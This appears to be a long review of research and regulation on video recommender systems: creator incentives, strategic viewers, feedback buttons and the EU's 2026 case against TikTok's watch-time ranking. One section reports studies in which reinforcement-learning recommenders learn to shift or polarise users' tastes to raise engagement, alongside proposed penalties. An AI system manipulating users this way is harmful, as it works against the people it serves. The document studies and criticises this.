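The result depends on viewers differing from one another. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are identical, ranking by engagement gets at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. The result also assumes that the platform can rank by quality directly, whereas real platforms would have to estimate quality from surveys and similar feedback. Viewers in the model can judge a video before watching it, but misleading thumbnails work because real viewers can't.

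The model also suggests that making tricks harder can lower quality. In the first example, where viewers are identical, the average quality watched falls from 0.67 to 0.14 when tricks go from taking no effort to taking half as much effort as quality. Creators still need tricks to win, so they put effort into tricks that would have gone into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula could improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This holds only while tricks take less effort than quality. If tricks took more, the creators in the example would drop them, and quality would return to 0.67.

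To test whether quality and tricks rise together, the researchers used survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured a tweet's quality by its likes and its tricks by how angry the reader judged it to be. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was not significant for non-political tweets in the chronological feed.

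These correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality in this test. A like is a form of engagement, so if anger makes people more likely to like a tweet, angry tweets will get more likes without being better. A more convincing test would compare how misleading a video's title is with a separate judgement of the video's quality, such as an expert's rating of an educational video.

### A recommender that learns too slowly

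*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, a paper by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues for the 2026 FORC conference, studies a platform that has to recommend a creator before it knows how good their new video is. The platform relies on how viewers responded to the creator's earlier videos, so each video affects how the platform treats later ones. A setting called the learning rate controls how strongly each response changes the creator's chances of being recommended in the future.

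Standard learning algorithms use small learning rates, which shrink over time or with the length of the planned run, so that a few unusual responses don't mislead them. The creator pays for a good video now but gets only a slightly better chance of later recommendations. Suppose that effort costs its own square, and that creators value each period at β times the one before. Leaving aside random recommendations and the end of the game, the paper's limit becomes

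*effort ≤ learning rate × β ÷ (1 − β)*

If β is 0.9, effort can't exceed nine times the learning rate, so it approaches zero as the rate does. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, lowers the maximum effort from 0.9 to 0.09.

Simply raising the learning rate causes other problems, because creators may then have no stable strategy. Hu and colleagues instead have the platform permanently stop recommending anyone whose quality falls below a threshold. With P equal creators, each can expect a 1 in P chance of the next recommendation, so it is worth staying as long as

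*effort² < β ÷ P*

With ten creators and β at 0.9, the platform can demand effort of just under 0.3 in every period except the last, no matter how slowly it learns. If it sets this threshold too high, creators will put in little or no effort and accept removal.

When there are more creators, each puts in less effort because each has a smaller chance of being recommended. A second algorithm reduces this problem by giving creators separate audiences and setting a standard to meet for each audience, so that they specialise instead of all competing for the same viewers.

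The model makes strong assumptions. The platform knows the quality of every video, including those it never recommended, and no new creators replace those it removes. Creators plan all their videos at the start. A real platform would have to infer quality from clicks and watch time, which would make the threshold much riskier. It could permanently exclude a creator for making a good video with a dull thumbnail.

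### Exploration and output

A recommender explores when it shows people videos other than those it predicts they will like best. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models how exploration affects how much creators produce. In the model, each creator has a fixed subject and quality and chooses only how many videos to make. Making more videos attracts more viewers but also raises production costs.

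Suppose two creators compete for an audience worth 100, and each video costs 1 to make. The audience likes everything by the first creator and nothing by the second. Let s be the first creator's share of viewing when both make the same number of videos. The model's equilibrium is then

*videos by each creator = 100 × s × (1 − s)*

Without matching, s is 0.5, so each creator makes 25 videos and half of all viewing satisfies the audience. If accurate matching raises s to 0.9, 90 percent of viewing satisfies the audience, but each creator makes only 9 videos. The second creator has little chance of winning viewers, and the first would keep most of them anyway, so neither gains much from making another video.

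Yao and colleagues proved that for identical viewers, closer matching always raises satisfaction but, beyond some point, reduces total output. They found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 varied viewers and 200 creators. They also searched for the amount of exploration that maximized satisfaction plus half of output. The best amount scored more than 20 percent higher than almost exact matching, mainly by exploring more with viewers who were easy to please. That gain depends on how much weight output gets, and in the small example, half of the lost videos were ones that nobody wanted.

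Exploration may also affect what creators make. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) model creators who choose their subject while quality and quantity stay fixed. In the model, creators move towards content with broad appeal when exploration is high and specialise when it is low. When matching is looser, a video for beekeepers is shown to everyone rather than just beekeepers, so a video about pets may do better. Together, the two models suggest that more exploration could produce more videos but less variety, although neither includes both choices.

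### Who gains from better recommendations

Short-video feeds seem to give unknown creators a better chance of a hit. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou with 4.7 million on Bilibili, a Chinese platform for longer videos, all uploaded over the same two weeks. The typical video lasted 18 seconds on Kuaishou and 59 on Bilibili. Views on Kuaishou were more concentrated on the top videos, but they also varied more among videos by the same person, so ordinary creators were more likely to make a hit. That variation also gave a creator with a hit less reason to expect the next video to do as well. The platforms also differ in audience and subject matter, so the comparison can't show that the recommender caused these differences.

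Between February and April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment in which it kept some subscribers on a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days while others received every improvement it released. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees during the project, analysed the results for 8,559,252 subscribers in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. They divided titles into superstars (the most-played 5 percent), the middle tail (the next 45 percent) and the long tail (the least-played half).

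The improved recommender moved both recommendations and plays from the superstars to the middle tail, and the long tail hardly changed. A standard index of concentration, the sum of every title's squared share, fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. Subscribers also used the service more:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
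| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to the amount of data available. A recommender that cannot predict someone's taste well recommends popular titles. As it improves, it can identify the audience for a moderately popular film, but the least popular films still have too few viewers for it to do the same.

Subscribers gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings, but they rated a slightly smaller share of their plays positively, and a slightly smaller share lasted at least 30 minutes. People may have been trying more titles they were less sure about. The researchers could not establish whether the newly chosen titles suited viewers better.

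The experiment measures only how viewers respond, because most of Netflix's films and series were finished long before the 60-day test and couldn't be re-edited during it. Both groups also chose from the same catalogue, so any change a studio did make would have affected both. On YouTube or TikTok, creators who noticed that moderately popular subjects were gaining viewers could start making more videos about them within days, and the extra competition might remove the gain.

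### Cheap video made with AI

Generative AI lowers the cost of both tricks and quality. A creator can use it to produce dozens of sensational thumbnails or to animate a science lesson that was once too expensive to make. Cao and colleagues found that AI-made micro-dramas are a distinct style with its own conventions. In the quality-and-tricks model, the outcome depends on which of the two costs falls further and how many more people start making videos.

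In the first example, with free tricks and identical viewers, raising only the number of creators, from 2 to 100, reduces the average quality of an upload from 0.5 to 0.01. About 95 of the 100 videos have a quality below 0.01. But the average quality of what people watch falls only from 0.67 to 0.50, because the platform still finds the best video. Many worthless uploads therefore do limited harm to viewers as long as the recommender can recognise them.

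A real recommender learns about a new video partly by showing it to people. In late 2025 Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 Shorts it received (21 percent) to be low-quality AI videos. Among 15,000 of the world's most popular channels, it found 278 (about 2 percent) that contained only such videos. The recommender has little information about a new account's preferences, so established users may see far fewer of these videos. Kapwing used only one account and judged quality itself, and its figures do not measure whether viewers were dissatisfied.

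Platforms still allow such videos, but have mostly restricted how they earn money or how they appear. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos cannot earn advertising revenue, and renamed its rule on "repetitious" content to "inauthentic" content. Creators on YouTube may still earn money from videos made with AI, but must disclose realistic synthetic scenes. TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI video, and in November 2025 it announced a control that lets people see less AI content. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised in January 2026 to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos. He also wrote that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's own AI tools in December.

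YouTube's payment rule resembles the threshold that Hu and colleagues propose, but it affects only the creator's income, and the video can still be recommended. It should discourage people who make videos in bulk for advertising revenue more than those who are selling a product or promoting a cause. It also depends on how repetitive a channel is, which is easier to judge than whether viewers benefit. A polished AI video that keeps people watching without benefiting them could comply with all these rules.

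### Tests on real creators

The best-supported assumption in these models is that creators make more when they get more viewers. Yao and colleagues describe another team's field experiment, in which a large video platform gave some creators extra exposure. Those creators made significantly more videos, with no loss of quality. In a second experiment, on a video-sharing network, recommending popular content increased viewing but could reduce how much people produced. This fits the predicted trade-off between viewers' satisfaction and creators' output, although recommending popular content is different from matching content closely to each viewer. At Instagram, sending more viewers to popular creators often reduced engagement from less prominent ones, but a confidentiality agreement prevents Yao and colleagues from publishing the details.

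Creators also respond to money, as Kerkhof showed with the ten-minute advertising rule, and to loopholes in a ranking, as the reply girls did. But the central predictions about quality have much less support. The only test of whether quality and tricks rise together used tweets. Immorlica and colleagues did not test on real creators whether ranking by quality would eventually produce more engagement, and Hu and colleagues offer proofs but no data on whether slow learning makes creators try less.

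Such tests are difficult even for the platforms. Hron and colleagues point out that a company can't easily assign creators to separate versions of a ranking, and that creators take time to adapt. Creators make the same video for everyone, so viewers in both halves of an A/B test would see any change a creator made in response to one ranking. One alternative is to run each ranking in different countries or language groups for a year, though creators who work across them would still make the comparison less reliable.

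Outside researchers have lacked even basic records of who was making videos and how large their audiences were. *TubeCensus* (2026) begins to fill this gap with a public dataset of YouTube channels and their subscriber counts over time. It gives the 2012 algorithm change as an example of what researchers have been unable to study. Researchers could use subscriber counts to see which channels grew after that change, but they would still have to watch the videos to find out whether they became better or merely harder to stop watching.

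## From 2023: viewers who change what they watch to steer their recommendations

Many viewers know that an app learns from what they watch, and some, called strategic viewers, change what they watch or like to influence later recommendations. They may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it, or let a dull one play to the end because they want more videos on its subject.

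Engineers usually build recommenders on the assumption that viewers don't change what they watch to steer their recommendations. If someone plays a video for 40 seconds, engineers assume that the time depended only on the person and the video, not on which system recommended it. This lets them train a new model on data they collected under the old one. The assumption fails if viewers also consider how their watch time will affect later recommendations.

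### Skipping a cat video

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, define the difference formally. Let U(B, Z) be the value a viewer gets from responding to video Z with behaviour B, such as watching it all or swiping away. A naive viewer thinks only about the current video:

*naive: choose B to maximise U(B, Z)*

A strategic viewer thinks about all n videos in the session:

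*strategic: choose a way of behaving that maximises the expected total U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(Bₙ, Zₙ)*

The later videos depend on how the viewer responds to the earlier ones, or at least the viewer believes they do. If there is only one video, the two rules are the same.

Their example is someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears a feed full of cats. Suppose that a cat video is worth 3 points to this viewer and an average video from a mixed feed is worth 4 (the numbers are invented). The viewer believes that watching the cat video will fill the rest of the feed with cats, and that skipping it will keep the feed mixed. With m more videos to come, the totals are

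*watch: 3 + 3m*

*skip: 0 + 4m*

Skipping is better if m is more than 3, so a viewer settling in for the evening should swipe past the cat video, while one about to put the phone down should watch it. When a viewer skips the video, the platform records a very short play and wrongly treats it as a sign that the viewer didn't like it.

If the same viewer believed that only likes counted, they could watch the cat video without liking it and get 3 + 4m. Their watch time therefore depends on what they believe about the algorithm as well as on how much they like cats. Correcting for video length would not help, because the platform doesn't know what they believe. Watch time is still a poor guide to what this viewer enjoys, even though they have no trouble with self-control, unlike the viewer in the two-selves model.

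### What TikTok users say they do

For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60 percent said they did something to curate their feed. About 21 percent made a point of watching the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17 percent used likes, follows and similar signals. One person wrote, "I am careful to watch completely videos that fall under the correct category", and did so even when a video didn't interest them.

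The survey also asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect recommendations. About 30 percent said they would watch different things. Some said they would watch videos they had been avoiding so as not to clog up their feed.

The survey had only 100 complete responses, although the paper calls it large-scale, so sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way. The respondents were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they were older than TikTok's typical users. They may also think about algorithms more than most people do.

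### Why people with unusual tastes may avoid popular videos

Haupt and colleagues then built a signalling model, in which viewers know their own tastes and the platform infers them from behaviour. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing into recommendations. Each new user then has a trial period with a range of videos, and afterwards gets whichever kind the rule selects. In the model, the platform's interests match its viewers' exactly, so any harm comes from the signalling alone.

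In the main example, all viewers like mainstream videos. Minority viewers also like specialist videos, while majority viewers also like a kind that only they enjoy. The platform assumes that people watch what they like. It recommends specialist videos to anyone who watched one during the trial or watched nothing, and the videos only the majority enjoys to everyone else.

Consider a minority viewer who would enjoy 90 percent of mainstream videos and 90 percent of specialist ones. Each video they enjoy is worth one point, and recommendations after the trial count for twice as much. The trial is so short that they would play an average of only 0.3 mainstream videos and 0.3 specialist ones. Playing the mainstream videos they like is therefore worth 0.3 points. The risk is that they play at least one mainstream video and no specialist ones, which has a probability of 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.192.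 The platform would then take them for a majority viewer, which would cost them 1.8 points:

*gain from watching mainstream videos = 0.30*

*expected loss = 0.192 × 1.8 = 0.35*

So this viewer does better by skipping mainstream videos they would have enjoyed. According to the paper, minority viewers also play specialist videos they dislike, to make their tastes clearer, and some survey respondents described doing this. But the example doesn't show why they would, because under its rule anyone who avoids the other two kinds of video gets specialist recommendations anyway.

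Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that if viewers care enough about future recommendations, at least some will misrepresent their tastes. When there are two groups of viewers, this also hurts others in the same group. If birdwatchers all avoid comedy, the platform treats watching comedy as a sign that a viewer isn't a birdwatcher, so a birdwatcher who does watch a comedy clip is less likely to get videos about birds.

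Steering can also help other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who distort their ratings to promote content they think deserves a larger audience, and finds that no user ends up worse off.

Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Give minority viewers more weight.** Engineers could train the model on extra copies of these viewers' data, so that it recommends specialist videos more readily when someone's history is ambiguous. More majority viewers would then get videos they don't want.
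- **Ignore some viewing.** The platform could promise that watching mainstream videos will not affect recommendations, in effect switching on a private mode automatically. Minority viewers could then enjoy these videos safely, as long as they believed the promise, but the platform would have less information about everyone.
- **Change the trial period.** The platform could start with videos that people are likely to enjoy and that also reveal their tastes. These aims often conflict, because a clip that everyone loves reveals nothing about anyone.

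The paper supports these remedies with proofs but does not test them on a platform. It also assumes that viewers know the platform's rule exactly, whereas the survey respondents were guessing.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, then excluded those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657 for analysis. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any average difference between the groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

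At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no such information.

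People told that likes and dislikes counted used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that listening time counted. The table shows average effects in the second session. The first column compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't, and the other two compare people given each description with people given no information.

| Measure | Expected recommendations | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts |
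|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +3.6 | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Average time per song | about a fifth shorter | no clear change | no clear change |

The last row matters most for watch time. People who expected recommendations moved through the songs faster, apparently to give the system more feedback. A platform that judged songs by listening time would have concluded that this group liked the music less, although the songs came from the same random selection. But people who heard that listening time counted did not change their average listening time. Their times varied somewhat more, so they may have spent longer on songs they liked and less on the rest, but this difference in variation was not statistically significant after adjusting for the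 number of comparisons.

### Were the participants just being helpful?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, so someone who hears that likes count may press the like button for that reason alone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues give three reasons this cannot fully explain their results. First, the promise of recommendations didn't mention any particular behaviour, but it changed several. Second, people who heard about listening time also used likes and dislikes less, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. Third, people under 35 responded to the promise mainly by skipping more, while older people responded mainly with likes and other clicks, which is hard to explain as obedience to the same instructions.

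The first reason is the most persuasive. The second is weaker, because "pay attention to listening time" could easily imply that the buttons matter less. The age pattern is also uncertain, since only the difference in skips was statistically significant.

Another result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people respond to a description of the algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more strongly, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. People who expected no recommendations also adjusted to the descriptions, perhaps because of habits from other services or because they wanted to help. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behaviour than the often-quoted figure of 1.9.

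In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of respondents described steering the services they normally use. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One person had clicked "like" on a song they hated because they wanted more punk recommendations. To keep their recommendations varied, another sometimes walked out of the room and left YouTube playing, which YouTube would have counted as watch time.

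It is unclear how well the findings apply to video. The researchers expect more steering on TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm. But TikTok doesn't tell its users which signal to concentrate on before each session, and steering every swipe for an hour would take far more effort than for five minutes. Songs also differ from videos in that people often play them in the background. The experiment shows that people can adjust their behaviour to a recommender, but not how much of the watch time on a video platform is strategic.

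A company that discovers people are using likes strategically may rely more on watch time, which seems harder to fake. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) warn that people will adapt to this change too once they find out about it. In their model, steering can help a platform in the short run by providing information it would otherwise miss, but it causes problems when the platform uses the data to predict how people would behave under a different algorithm. A/B tests have a similar weakness, since a new ranking may get more likes only because people are trying harder to correct it.

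### Does watching longer change the feed?

Steering by watch time makes sense only if watch time affects recommendations. Researchers outside a company can test this with automated accounts that behave identically except for how long they play videos.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in January and February 2025. In some pairs, one account spent longer on videos with hashtags about subjects such as food, games and pets. Playing these videos in full once or twice made only a modest difference to their share of the feed, but playing them four times clearly increased it. An earlier audit had found almost no further effect once an account played more than 75 percent of a video. TikTok may have changed its system between the audits, but the earlier one was also flawed because its accounts sometimes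 spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others.

Mosnar and colleagues found that watching affected the feed more than liking or following did. But when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost complete, while most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of real people who used only the website. TikTok's recommender may never have received those signals, so the comparison is unreliable. Chance also plays a large part in such audits, as the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of only 10 percent.

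Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) studied YouTube Shorts in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, using browsers with no account or history. They started from videos about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea and followed the feed for up to 50 more, spending 3, 15 or 60 seconds on each. At all three viewing times, the feed soon moved to more popular and more cheerful videos. The clearest difference was that at 60 seconds, every fifth video was usually an advertisement.

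These results are weak evidence about steering. Each browser spent the same time on every video, so YouTube could not infer a preference from its viewing. In a better test, each browser would spend 60 seconds on videos about one subject and 3 seconds on everything else.

### Telling the platform directly

Viewers would have less reason to disguise what they enjoy if they could tell the platform what they don't want. YouTube and TikTok both have a "Not interested" button, but studies disagree about how well such buttons work.

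In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch videos on one topic until YouTube recommended more of them, then try to get rid of those recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of them on average. But 44 percent of the people they surveyed didn't know the button existed.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study with 22,722 volunteers, was much less encouraging. Mozilla estimated the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

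| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. Part of the gap between 88 and 11 percent probably comes from how the button was used. The automated accounts had watched only one topic and pressed the button repeatedly, while a real person may press it once and keep watching similar videos. The studies also counted unwanted recommendations differently.

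On TikTok, some users complained that the app forgot what they had told it, and researchers at Northeastern University set out to test this, according to Northeastern Global News (2026). Their paper is Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They found a way to copy one automated account's viewing history to several new ones, so that each copy started with the same apparent tastes. They then had the copies of an account that had watched cooking videos behave differently over the next 200 videos:

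| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last group played each cooking video before rejecting it, yet its share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history, so the button outweighed the watch time. Going by this result, the cat lover could watch the video, press the button and still avoid a feed full of cats, though they might then see hardly any. TikTok makes this harder than it needs to be, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

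Kaplan and colleagues ran the comparison 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as the topics. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the runs. They then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Compared with accounts that went on rejecting it, these accounts saw the topic return in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button.

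The paper calls this a relapse, but a feed should respond when someone's interests really change. The relapse is a problem mainly for people trying to give something up. If someone rejects betting videos for a week and then watches a few in a weak moment, TikTok may treat those views as their latest preference. Betting returned less often than the other topics, in two runs after skipping and in one after using the button.

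### When the recommender changes the viewer

Recommendations can also change what viewers like. A platform that optimises total viewing over months might gain a lot from this, because it could lead viewers towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, while a platform that optimises each recommendation for the next few minutes gains nothing.

Suppose a viewer watches varied videos for 30 minutes a day. If the app shows only celebrity gossip, they watch for 20 minutes a day for the first three days, then acquire a taste for it and watch for 40. (These numbers are also invented.) Over n days, where n is at least 3, total viewing is

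*varied: 30n*

*gossip: 60 + 40 × (n − 3)*

Gossip produces more viewing if n is greater than 6, so a system that maximizes viewing over one day will keep showing varied videos, while one that maximizes it over ten days will switch to gossip. The system can learn to do this just by trying both approaches and measuring which leads to more viewing, even if nobody intends it or knows that the viewer's tastes can change.

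*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that such strategies are bound to appear as platforms pursue long-term engagement. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of a sequence of actions, is particularly suited to finding them. In theory, optimizing over a short period would prevent this, because tastes change too slowly for the system to link the change to its recommendations. But it would also stop the system from learning that people regret their viewing and eventually leave.

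Simulations show that this incentive can lead a recommender to manipulate its users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a simple recommender on simulated users whose political views could shift. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, which made their later clicks easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using a model trained on past behaviour to estimate such effects before a system launches, and penalising the system if it moves people's tastes too far from how they would have developed without it. In the paper's simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder, because someone who gradually learns to love jazz may also end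 up listening for longer.

The simulated users changed their tastes because the researchers programmed them to, but real people may resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting, even though the platform would earn more if they accepted every recommendation. A related model, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations, which suggests that many don't resist much.

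There is much less evidence from real viewers. In Naijia Liu and colleagues' experiment, slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions, and the lasting drop in use in the Douyin experiment could be a change of habit rather than taste. Neither study tested whether a system rewarded for long-term viewing would learn to change people's tastes.

The systems companies have described also tend to have short time horizons. Even YouTube's Learned Ranking Function, which trains on a few days of data, could hardly learn a plan that took months. But engineers choose between versions of a recommender by running experiments that last weeks. If one version happens to shift people's tastes towards videos they watch for longer, engineers may adopt it, even though the model itself predicts only one video ahead.

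To find out whether this happens, a platform could randomly assign people to recommenders with short or long horizons for several months, then give everyone the same feed and compare what they choose. It would also have to ask them what they like, because someone who now skips cat videos may have lost interest in cats, or may just have learned that watching one brings more recommendations like it.

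## From 2024: regulators and courts against viewing time as a signal

For more than a decade, platforms decided for themselves how much weight to give watch time. In November 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), told TikTok that it should stop using watch time to recommend videos. The Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the United States, pressure has come mainly from lawsuits, which have dealt less directly with ranking.

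### The duty to assess and reduce risk

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains the two articles of the DSA that matter most. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to users' mental health, and to consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

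Neither article forbids any particular ranking signal, so a platform may rank by watch time if it assesses the risks properly and does enough to reduce them. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed the risks badly or did too little to reduce them, not that its feed made anyone ill.

TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment gave the Commission useful material. The company acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of what it calls "concentrated content" may harm them even when every video follows its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to all "online engagement risks", a category that also includes dangerous challenges and long hours on the app. It rated their severity medium-high, their probability "likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards medium. These ratings don't show how often the feed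 serves a long run of similar videos.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of videos on subjects that are acceptable in a single video but may be harmful when repeated. According to Isola, TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, and it supports the medium rating with counts of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those counts don't measure the effect of dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. A better test would compare users whose feeds have dispersion with users whose feeds don't.

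### February 2026: addictive design

The Commission opened its case on 19 February 2024. IT-Online reported that the case covered, among other matters, addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender and the risks to minors. On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. That criticism is plausible, since people in the digital addiction experiment mostly could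 not immediately override the time limits that reduced their phone use.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Most of these complaints would apply to a feed that never used watch time. A platform could show videos in the order people posted them and still let the feed run forever, or rank by watch time and stop after ten videos. Ranking determines which video comes next, while autoplay and infinite scroll determine how much effort a viewer needs to stop before that video starts. In the two-selves model, either could raise *p*, the chance that a viewer continues without really wanting to. The February findings cover both kinds of feature in one case,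 so they give little idea of how much harm the Commission attributes to ranking.

### November 2026: rabbit holes

IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a further finding in July, about the safety of minors' accounts. The Commission then turned to ranking. On 6 November it preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risk of rabbit holes. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) reports that officials distinguished this case from those about notifications and endless scrolling, and called it the first time that EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

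In the alleged feedback loop, someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, and TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces the Commission's list of possible effects, which includes sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction and worsened eating disorders.

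A simple model with invented numbers shows how fast such a loop could run. Suppose that 5 percent of a teenager's feed is about dieting. She stays for 20 seconds on each dieting video and 10 seconds on each of the others, and the platform fills the next batch in proportion to the time she spent on each subject. Then

*odds of a dieting video in the next batch = odds in this batch × (20 ÷ 10)*

The odds double with each batch, so dieting makes up 63 percent of the feed after five batches and 93 percent after eight. The effect is the same whether she stays longer out of worry or pleasure.

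TikTok's real feed responds less mechanically to viewing time. In the 2025 audit of its website, playing videos on a subject in full once or twice only modestly changed that subject's share of the feed. Amnesty International found a stronger response in its tests. According to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), those tests showed that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

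The Commission's investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. An official described these as the "least harmful" category and said the damage came from chains of hundreds or thousands of similar videos. Another official said the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

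Such an analysis can show how repetitive a feed becomes, but other evidence is needed to show whether the repetition harms people and how much of it they would have looked for anyway. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests. These limits matter less for enforcing the law, which requires platforms to deal with risks, than for estimating how many people the feed has hurt.

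The Commission also says TikTok's remedies for viewers don't work. In its view, dispersion does too little, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the viewer's stated choice. The Northeastern experiment supports the claim that the button's effect fades. Unwanted videos could return within minutes once accounts stopped pressing it, according to PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*. But the button outweighed watch time while the accounts kept pressing it.

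### What the Commission wants changed

Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok's recommendations to follow what people explicitly say they want "rather than" implicit signals such as watch time, which could mean anything from a change of weights to a ban. The press release is more specific, as Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) relays it. TikTok should rely more on explicit preferences *and* disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content, so giving watch time a smaller weight would not be enough. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports the same two demands.

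In the press release, the Commission also asks for controls that are easier to find and for regular tests of the algorithm. It gives all four changes as examples of what it considers necessary "at this stage" and has not yet ordered any of them.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture. It also said it gives people direct control over what they see. As of mid-November, TikTok had yet to reply formally. Before it does, it can examine the Commission's file. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators.

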